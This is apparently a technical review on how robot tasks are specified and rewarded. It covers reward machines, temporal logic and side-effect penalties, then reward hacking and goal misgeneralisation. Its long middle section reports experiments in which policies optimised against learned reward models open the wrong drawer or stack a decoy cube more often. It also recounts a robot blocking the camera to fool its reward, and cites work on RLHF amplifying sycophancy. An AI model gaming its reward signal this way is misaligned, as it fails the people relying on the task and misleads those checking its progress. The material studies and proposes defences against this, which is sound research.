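- The two unacceptable policies earn L_c + R_a and L_a + R_c.

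Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting only rescales the rewards for the right half, so it doesn't help.

The example follows a proof in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of executions, and proves that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also gives an efficient algorithm that, for a finite environment, finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. In tests on random tasks in environments with a few states, some tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and the share of inexpressible tasks grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because these were random tasks rather than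 household requests, the results don't show how often a robot's user would run into the problem.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves an exact test for tasks defined by their best policies. A suitable reward exists only if the designer can list the allowed actions for each state separately and accept every policy that keeps to those lists. In the wiping example, both directions would have to be on both lists, which would also allow policies that mix directions. If the state recorded the direction of the first wipe, the second list could depend on it and the problem would disappear.

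### A reward with a memory

A reward machine adds that kind of record. It has a few memory states and rules for moving between them, and its reward depends on those moves as well as on what the robot just did. Take "open the drawer, then place the mug on the tray". Either order ends with an open drawer and a mug on the tray, but this machine rewards only one of them:

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
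|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The drawer opens | Drawer opened | 0 |
| Start | The mug lands on the tray | Wrong order | 0 |
| Drawer opened | The mug lands on the tray | Done | 1 |

All other events leave the memory unchanged and earn nothing. If the arm opens the drawer and then places the mug, the memory moves to "Drawer opened" and then to "Done", and the arm earns a point. If the arm places the mug first, the memory moves to "Wrong order" and stays there. If the policy receives the memory state along with the camera image, the reward is again an ordinary Markov reward, and standard algorithms can optimise it.

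Whoever writes the table has to settle questions that the sentence left open. In this version, a robot that places the mug too early can't get the point by lifting it off again and starting over. An arm that opens the drawer, shuts it and then places the mug does get the point, though the person may not want that sequence.

The machine also needs something to detect the events, and a single false detection can put it in the wrong state. Suppose a classifier wrongly detects the mug on the tray in 1% of frames, independently, and the arm takes 50 frames to open the drawer. About 40% of correct attempts would then end in "Wrong order" (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Requiring several detections in a row would reduce these failures if the errors are independent.

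*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a simulated safety benchmark, already uses finite-state checks of this kind to test whether policies follow rules such as opening a container before inserting something and steadying it before pouring.

### Temporal logic

Temporal logic expresses requirements on a whole execution with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The order in the last example can be written as "the mug is not on the tray until the drawer is open, and eventually the mug is on the tray". Signal temporal logic adds time windows and measured quantities. It also gives each formula a robustness score, which is positive if the execution satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The score for "always" is the lowest margin over time, the score for "eventually" is the highest, and the score for "and" is the lower of the scores of its two parts.

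Suppose "gently" means that the drawer never moves faster than 10 cm/s. With v_t as its speed at time t, the robustness is

ρ = minimum over t of (10 − v_t)

If "gently" means a peak speed of at most 10 cm/s, a push that peaks at 6 cm/s scores +4 and a slam that peaks at 25 cm/s scores −15, even if both motions have the same first and last images. Someone still has to choose the 10 cm/s limit.

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to translate each instruction into one such formula. It then divides the formula into subtasks and copies every "always" requirement into each of them, so a rule about the stapler still applies after the first subtask. A planner chooses movements partly by their robustness. On 49 simulated tasks with extra requirements, the robot completed the task and met every requirement in 80% of cases. SmolVLA, a small VLA, did so in 14%,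 and a version of STeP with a generated cost function instead of a formula did so in 20%. The comparison with the cost-function version is more informative, because the rest of the system is the same. The formulas can use only conditions from a fixed list, so users can't constrain anything the engineers left off it.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. For each pair, they proved whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines can express every ranking that Markov rewards can. But reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express rankings that the other can't, so temporal logic is not simply a more powerful kind of reward.

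A linear temporal logic formula is either true or false for a given execution. If three policies each produce one fixed execution, the formula can't rank them as good, better and best, while a reward machine can give them 1, 2 and 3 points. But linear temporal logic can express "never drop the mug" as an absolute rule. If a policy that never drops the mug is changed to have a one-in-a-million chance of dropping it at each step, it will almost surely drop it eventually if it runs forever. Its probability of satisfying the rule therefore falls from 1 to 0, although its discounted reward hardly changes.

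According to Subramani and colleagues, none of the 17 formalisms combines the widest expressive range with easy optimisation by today's methods. They proved their results about expressiveness, but they only suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable and did not study this. The suspicion seems safe for at least one of them, a direct ranking of all possible policies, because nobody could write one down for a real robot. Subramani and colleagues also point out that many reward-learning methods output a number for a single transition. Such methods have the same limits as Markov rewards, however good their labels are.

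### Whole videos and demonstrations

A reward model that receives the whole video has the information to distinguish a gentle push from a slam, even when both end in the same state. Its training may still teach it to ignore the difference. For example, RoboReward's grading instructions base the grade only on the final state.

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine on real robot videos that people had scored. When comparing two attempts at picking up and placing objects, the models' rankings matched people's 72–77% of the time. For tool use, they matched only 52–62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People scored overall performance, so part of the drop may be unrelated to manner. One of the researchers' own recordings gives more direct evidence. The robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl,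 but all three models still gave high rewards.

Contact is particularly hard to judge from video. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that models often describe a wall or a piece of furniture correctly but fail to tell whether the robot is touching it. Impacts can also be brief. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that excessive force in simulated tabletop tasks typically lasted a single control step of 50 milliseconds. A model that samples 30 evenly spaced frames from a 10-second video has about a 15% chance of catching such a moment, and the frame would show contact but not force.

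Demonstrations show manner directly, along with many details that don't matter. *Shades of Success* (2026) separates the two by looking for what stays consistent across demonstrations, much as a goal distribution does with finished scenes. It then scores other executions against the constraints it finds. If people always carry the mug upright but take different paths, the angle counts as a constraint and the path doesn't. If they all happen to lift it unusually high, the method could also learn that height as a requirement, even though nobody intended it.

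Language can select a style from the range that the demonstrations cover. *TacStyle* (2026) learned a scale of wiping styles from 30 demonstrations at five heights and used the prompt to pick a point on it. It matched the requested style more accurately than most policies that took the prompt directly. One such policy came close in simulation, but it needed labels for every style, while TacStyle needed them only for the two extremes.

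Policies often complete a task without following instructions about its order or manner. In *RoboInF*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated tasks, each with 6 to 12 instructions that start from the same state. The instructions differ in details such as the order of switches, the route around a divider and the part of a laptop lid to push. Some lead to the same final state, so an ordinary success test can't show whether the robot complied. A scripted expert first carried out every instruction in each scene, so impossible requests can't explain the failures. Guo and colleagues tested two trained policies, π0.5 and OpenWAM, and two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash. All four completed the task more often than they completed it as instructed.

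### What nobody mentions

By default, a goal image requires every object that isn't part of the task to stay in place, while a sentence doesn't constrain those objects at all. Most people want something in between, where a stapler may shift a little but shouldn't break.

One remedy is a side-effect penalty:

reward = task reward − λ × D(s, b)

D measures how much the scene s differs from a baseline b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for putting the mug in the drawer and loses 0.1 for each object it displaces besides the mug. Sweeping three objects aside scores 0.7, so going around them is better because it scores 1. But if the robot has to move twelve pens to make room in the drawer, it scores −0.2 and would do better to leave the mug where it is.

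The choice of baseline causes other errors. If the baseline is the starting scene and a colleague takes the stapler, the robot can reduce its penalty by taking it back. Designers can instead compare the scene with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but then catching a mug as it rolls off the desk counts as a side effect, because the mug would otherwise have broken. Penalising only changes that are hard to undo gives little penalty for moving a stapler and a large one for breaking a mug, but it also penalises opening a sealed packet when someone has asked the robot to open it.

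Another approach treats the starting scene as evidence of what people want, since they have already been acting in it. Suppose a house of cards is standing on the desk. If people care about it, it had an 80% chance of surviving the week, and if they don't, 5%. With a prior probability of 20% that they care, Bayes' rule gives

P(care | still standing) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.8

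The robot should therefore steer around the cards, even though nobody mentioned them. The same reasoning fails when something stays in place through neglect. If a dirty mug has been on the desk for a week because everyone forgot it, a model that assumes people act on their preferences may infer that they want it there.

Fan and colleagues measured how often 24 VLAs cause harm that the task's success test ignores. Their rules forbid, for example, excessive force, tilting a held object, and moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm. On LIBERO, the 15 policies with success rates above 90% broke at least one rule in 18–28% of attempts. In a simulated kitchen, policies broke at least one rule in 38–56% of successful attempts. Policies that succeeded more often weren't necessarily safer. In one group of five kitchen policies, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of attempts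 with no broken rule stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

The share of successes that broke a rule depends heavily on the thresholds. With much looser limits, including 5 cm of movement instead of 5 mm, the average share fell from 19.6% to 2.4% on LIBERO and from 45.9% to 19.0% in the kitchen. In one kitchen task, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule. The task may require contact that the rule forbids, or all the policies may make the same avoidable contact.

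The same rules can supply training data. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on 607 pairs of successful attempts. Both attempts in a pair started from the same state, but one broke a rule. Averaged over three training runs, the share of attempts without violations rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. A reward for task success could not have taught the policy to prefer the attempt without a violation, because both attempts in each pair succeeded.

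Users can also state limits in words, separately from the task. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a safety filter, which overrides risky actions, to accept constraints stated in language. The filter reduced violations and partly transferred to constraints absent from training, but the user still has to think of the constraint.

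## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect learned reward

A flawed reward does limited harm when people use it only to sort recordings, because the scores don't change the recordings. But a policy trained on that reward learns to make high-scoring mistakes more often, so a flaw that affected a few recordings can come to affect a large share of the robot's attempts.

### Reward misspecification and reward hacking

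Let J_true(π) be policy π's expected total reward under a reward function that captures exactly what the person wants, and let J_learned(π) be its expected total reward under the learned reward function that engineers use instead. The learned reward is misspecified if the two reward functions rank some behaviours differently. Reward hacking occurs when training raises J_learned but lowers J_true.

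The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_learned(π) < J_learned(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but leaves the owner worse off. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic (worth 1) scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2).

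If policies may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. With a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs exist if the policies are varied enough. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition in a corrected version of the theorem. Almost any learned reward is therefore hackable in principle, and we can't tell from the definition which ones will cause trouble.

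Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less strict standard. They require the learned reward to correlate with the true one in the situations that a base policy, such as the policy before training, encounters. Reward hacking occurs if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, average speed was a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as cars drove normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

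Misspecification doesn't always have this result. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine misspecified rewards, and the true reward dropped in five cases. Some of the nine gave the right considerations the wrong weights, while others measured the wrong thing or covered too little of the situation.

### Low error and high regret

Engineers usually test a learned reward by measuring its error on recordings. After training, regret is what matters: the difference between the true reward of the best possible policy and that of the trained policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

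A learned reward can have a low average error and still produce a policy that always fails. Suppose the arm opens the wrong drawer in 10 of 1,000 recordings. The true reward is 1 for opening the right drawer and 0 for anything else. The learned reward is exactly right in the other 990 recordings but gives 1.1 for opening the wrong drawer. Its average error is only 10 × 1.1 / 1,000 = 0.011, but the policy that maximises it opens the wrong drawer every time and earns a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 1.

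The error looks small because the wrong drawer is rare in the recordings, but training then makes it common. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in language models. The reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, but it then scores outputs that grow less like them as the policy trains. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar warning about robot rewards.

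### The CriticHack experiments

In October 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, measured what this does to a robot policy. Their main task is to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. A program labels each attempt from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never receive:

- **Success:** the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open.
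- **Wrong-object failure:** the task fails, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
- **Other failure:** everything else, mostly attempts that achieve little.

The initial policy was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by refining random noise. It learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward. Luo and colleagues then trained its 251.7 million parameters by reinforcement learning, in 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success at the end of each attempt, based on eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer".

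As a control, they repeated the training with true task completion, measured by the simulator, as the reward. The initial policy, training method and number of attempts were the same, so a consistent difference in results has to come from the reward. They evaluated every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer (a wrong-object failure) in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6 points. Across five runs with each reward, the change in wrong-object failures ranged from +9.2 to +13.5 points for Robometer and from −0.4 to +4.1 points for true completion.

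Luo and colleagues also tried RoboReward-8B, which learned partly from synthetic failures, and the training recipe published with Robometer. That recipe adds a progress reward and ends the attempt once Robometer's success estimate passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures.

Finally, they ran some of the policies on a real Franka arm without further training. In the robot columns below, each row covers 120 trials.

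| Reward used in training | Simulation: change in success | Simulation: change in wrong-object failures | Robot: success | Robot: wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | – | – |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | – | – |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

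On the robot, the gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and true completion is 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25), so the effect is real but its size on hardware is uncertain.

Over eight Robometer runs, including three repetitions, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase came from successes in which the robot also pulled the upper drawer open by more than 20 mm.

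Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Over eight runs of each kind, Robometer gave higher scores to the policies trained on it than to those trained on true completion, although they succeeded 4.5 points less often. Robometer is therefore hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. By Laidlaw and colleagues' standard, no hacking occurred if success is all that matters, because success rose above its starting level. But if a success has value 1 and opening the wrong drawer has value −c, the trained policy is worse than the initial one when 10.9 × c is more than 10.2, or c is above about 0.94. This includes the case where opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good.

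### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

AUROC, a standard measure of how well a model separates successes from failures, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when the only failures counted were those involving the wrong object.

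The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 352 were other failures, and Robometer separated those from successes well, with an AUROC of 0.914. The remaining 72 were wrong-object failures, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. Something close to this happened with another initial policy, the warm start, which had already been trained on learned rewards. Across 20,992 attempts by that policy and its successors, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was 0.372, which is worse than guessing.

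Luo and colleagues rescored the same camera frames with different instructions to find out what Robometer had missed. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero, so the instruction affects the score. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747, higher than the 0.602 for attempts that opened the top one. Robometer's scores reflect the kind of task but largely not which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B also scored opening the middle drawer higher when the instruction named the top one.

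The success rate doesn't show the problem either, because it counts all failures the same. In the warm-start runs on Robometer, training turned 189 failures of other kinds into wrong-object failures and 302 into successes. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly replaced attempts that had achieved little, either with successes or with wrong-object failures.

### Which outcomes become more common

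A short derivation explains this pattern. Many training methods reward a policy for high scores and penalise it for moving away from the initial policy π₀. Written over whole executions τ, the objective is to choose the probabilities π(τ) that maximise

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β is the price of moving. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, which brings in a constant μ. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(τ) to zero gives

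r(τ) − β log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) ) − β − μ = 0

Solving for π(τ), and absorbing everything that is the same for all executions into the proportionality sign, gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp( r(τ) / β )

The best policy under this objective is the initial one with every execution reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

We can estimate the effect on the drawer task by assuming that every execution in a class gets the same reward and that β is 1. Robometer gave the initial policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures an average of 0.61. The overall average of 0.32 implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures.

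| Outcome | Share before | Reward r | exp(r) | Share × exp(r) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23.2% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.260 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58.4% |

The products add up to 1.408, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Success and wrong-object failures both rise, even though Robometer scores successes slightly higher. With a smaller penalty for moving, β = 0.25, they reach about 42% and 31% respectively.

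When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average. Most attempts here are poor, so wrong-object failures can become more common even if they earn less reward than successes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) found the same condition for language models that agree with users' false beliefs, and showed that the effect vanishes if the initial policy never produces the behaviour, because there is nothing to reweight.

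When optimisation is strong, the highest scores matter more than the averages. If every attempt in a class received the same reward, optimisation would eventually favour successes on the drawer task, by 0.64 to 0.61. But real scores vary within each class, and in the warm-start study 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues optimised this strongly in a restricted experiment, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts while successes fell from 12 to 4, which measuring the success rate would have revealed.

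The formula only approximates the main experiments. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. Reweighting only changes how often the policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training also creates new ones.

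### A prediction on another task

In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy picks a cube mainly by its position, so taking the decoy more often means taking the target less often. Additional decoy stacks therefore replace target stacks more than they replace attempts that stack nothing.

Robometer scored stacks higher when the robot took the cube from position B than from position A, whichever cube it used. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that with a near-red decoy cube, training on Robometer would increase wrong-object stacks if the decoy was at B but not if it was at A. With the decoy at B, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. With the decoy at A, training on Robometer also eliminated them.

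A third prediction also held. Wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero when training mixed near-red and blue decoys, all at B. Robometer gave the blue decoys low scores, and because the policy chose the same position for both colours, those scores also led it to avoid the near-red ones.

### Checking a reward before training

The rule can be tested without training anything:

1. Run the initial policy once, for a few hundred attempts.
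2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. The check was right in all nine of their main studies, although in two they applied it only after training. The table shows six of the nine studies.

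| Study | Wrong-object average | Average of competing attempts | Wrong-object rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, warm start, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy at B, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
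| Stacking, near-red decoy at A, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |

The check can go wrong if the user compares against the wrong attempts. In the last row, the competing attempts are the target stacks. The average over all attempts was only 0.34, so a user who compared against that, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase. The user has to know which kinds of attempt the policy trades off against each other. In stacking, finding this out took a separate analysis of how the policy chooses a cube.

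The check also covers only failures that someone has thought to label. Dividing the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and everything else won't reveal that the reward favours slamming the drawer. The nine correct predictions cover two tasks and all come from the researchers who devised the rule. They are encouraging but don't show how often the rule would fail elsewhere.

### Resetting the objects nobody named

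One way to fix a reward that fails the check is to remove the credit for moving the wrong object, as Luo and colleagues do. After each simulated attempt, software returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the camera frames again and gives the new frames to Robometer. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer in its original position, so the attempt appears to have achieved nothing.

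On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, which is almost the same as when training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone to 69%, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the drawer policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

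Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back still amplified the failures, so the benefit comes from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer that far, and training with this rule cut successes to 25.

The repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore every object's position and an instruction that names everything the robot should move. "Clear the table", for example, names none of the objects on it. If the robot has to push an unnamed box aside to reach a mug, the reset puts the box back in the way.

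The reset also hides damage. If the arm knocks a stapler off the desk while putting the mug away, the new frames show the stapler in its original place, so the reward can't penalise the fall. Opening the wrong drawer no longer earns points, but it doesn't lose any either, so a user who cares about side effects needs a separate penalty computed from the original scene.

Another option is to learn the reward from labelled attempts at the task. Luo and colleagues trained policies from the warm start, using a small success classifier as the reward. The classifier had learned from 384 labelled attempts, some of them by policies already optimised against a learned reward. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. However, the classifier works only for that task, so it lacks the main advantage of a general reward model.

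### Keeping the policy close to where it started

It might seem safer to optimise more gently, and there is a theorem to support this. Let ρ be the correlation between the learned and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [ learned gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ]

where χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. If ρ is 0.8, the learned gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss.

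In the paper's simulation of insulin dosing, a policy trained with no penalty for departing from the base policy had a true reward of −599 thousand, against −72.6 thousand for the base policy. With a penalty on χ² divergence, the true reward improved to −47.6 thousand. The more common penalty on changes in individual actions gave no improvement over the base policy. Small changes in each dose can add up to very different glucose levels, which a penalty on actions alone largely misses.

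Staying close to the starting policy wouldn't have prevented the drawer failure. The theorem's guarantee covers only the total true reward, and that increased if true reward means success. In the warm-start runs on Robometer, wrong-object failures had already risen slightly at the first checkpoint, and they kept rising as the policy moved further from its starting point. Luo and colleagues conclude that gentler optimisation only slows the amplification.

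Another option is to update the reward during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this for language models by retraining the reward model with more weight on examples that the current policy is likely to produce, which improved summaries and chat replies. On the drawer task, this reweighting could help only if the labelled data included wrong drawers. HIL-SERL, a robot system covered in *Physical AI*, instead corrects errors in its success classifier by adding new training examples.

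### Unsafe and superficial success

Learned rewards also overrate behaviour that doesn't involve the wrong object. Skalse and colleagues recount an early case in which a robot placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, and the reward model wrongly gave this a high reward.

Tian and colleagues, whose tests included a lid that hit a bowl, found a similar problem when a robot poured nuts from a cup onto a plate and spilled some beside it. The rewards from ReWiND and GVL kept rising during the spill. The movement looked like pouring, which would have been a sign of progress in most training data.

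They then tested whether GVL improves when its prompt includes examples of bad behaviour. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference, but videos of real failures improved agreement with people's rankings by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects. For pouring and tool use, GVL also needed examples of how the score should fall during a failed attempt, which gave an improvement of about 10%. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain on an unfamiliar task could be smaller.

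How much these errors matter depends on how engineers use the score. According to Liang and colleagues, choosing the best of several finished attempts requires only that the reward model rank them correctly. Training a policy on the score is more demanding, because it steers the policy towards behaviour that looks successful but fails the task. They recommend testing whether a reward model can select good candidates, reject behaviour known to be bad and guide small, controlled policy updates before using it for full optimisation.

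## Policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction

In the CriticHack experiments, the robot opened the wrong drawer more often because the learned reward gave it points for doing so. A policy can also go for the wrong object when every demonstration shows the right behaviour for its instruction, because it may learn a different rule that fits the same demonstrations.

### Goal misgeneralisation

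In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran quite skilfully to the end of the level. It had learned something like "go right", which had earned every available point in training.

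Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy gets a low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one used in training. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also get a low reward, but that would be a failure of capability. For goal misgeneralisation to occur, they say, training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They expect a policy to pick up the proxy when it is simpler to learn or earns reward more often.

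Reward misspecification can produce the same visible failure, but the training signal then scores the bad behaviour highly. Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets nothing from the reward it trained on. Engineers could tell the two problems apart by scoring recordings of a failure with the original training signal. A high score means that the reward needs fixing, while a low score means that the reward was fine and the training situations are the more likely problem.

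Many robot policies learn by imitation and never receive a reward, so they need a broader definition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives one that covers any kind of learning. A model meets the definition if, in the new situation, it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits a different goal. "Capable" means that a little extra tuning would get the model to do the task. The definition doesn't require the model to have any internal representation of a goal.

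One example involves the language model Gopher and no reinforcement learning. The prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values. When the expression was "6 + 2", Gopher asked for the value of 6 before answering. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which had been correct in all ten examples.

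### Why the scene can replace the sentence

Suppose the training recordings come from two desks. At the first desk the arm always shuts the left drawer, at the second it always picks up the stapler, and every recording is labeled accurately. A policy that follows the instruction and a policy that looks only at the desk then predict the same actions in every recording, so they have the same loss. They act differently only when the instruction doesn't match the desk, such as when someone at the first desk asks for the stapler.

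*LangForce* argues that much robot data is like this, because operators tend to repeat one task in a fixed scene. It expresses the problem as a bound. If v is the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side is the information that the action and the instruction share beyond what the image supplies. The right-hand side is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the instruction is once the image is known. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the entropy is 0 bits and the policy has nothing to learn from the instruction. With two equally common instructions, the entropy is 1 bit. If 98% of a scene's recordings have one instruction and 2% have another, it is only about 0.14 bits, so a policy that ignores the instruction loses very little information about the action.

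Training data also contains more images than instructions. Xu and colleagues point out in their work on APT that a recording with T steps supplies T pairs of images and actions but only one sentence of instruction.

*LangForce* trained a policy on camera images alone, without instructions, and tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. The policy succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions. The second policy would therefore have lost little by ignoring its instructions, though this doesn't show that it did. The gap was far larger on the part of LIBERO where several tasks share a scene.

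The same researchers also trained policies with and without instructions on two large collections of real robot recordings. The training loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without, which they regard as comparable. But in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded. They treat this as the key evidence that policies take a visual shortcut. But an ordinary policy with instructions reached 55.2% on SimplerEnv, so it had evidently learned something from language that the images alone did not teach.

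### Changing the target and nothing else

A more direct test is to keep the scene the same and change the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues did this in *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026), using LIBERO-Object, a part of LIBERO in which each scene contains six objects but has only one task. They kept the starting scene, type of movement and destination the same, and changed only which object the instruction named. The new object was always visible, within reach and present in the training data. They repeated the test with a real robot in six scenes.

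Two of the four policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are VLAs. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. The table shows which object the arm made a committed attempt to reach, and how often it then completed the task with that object.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object | Completed the task with the requested object | Completed the task with the original object |
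|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

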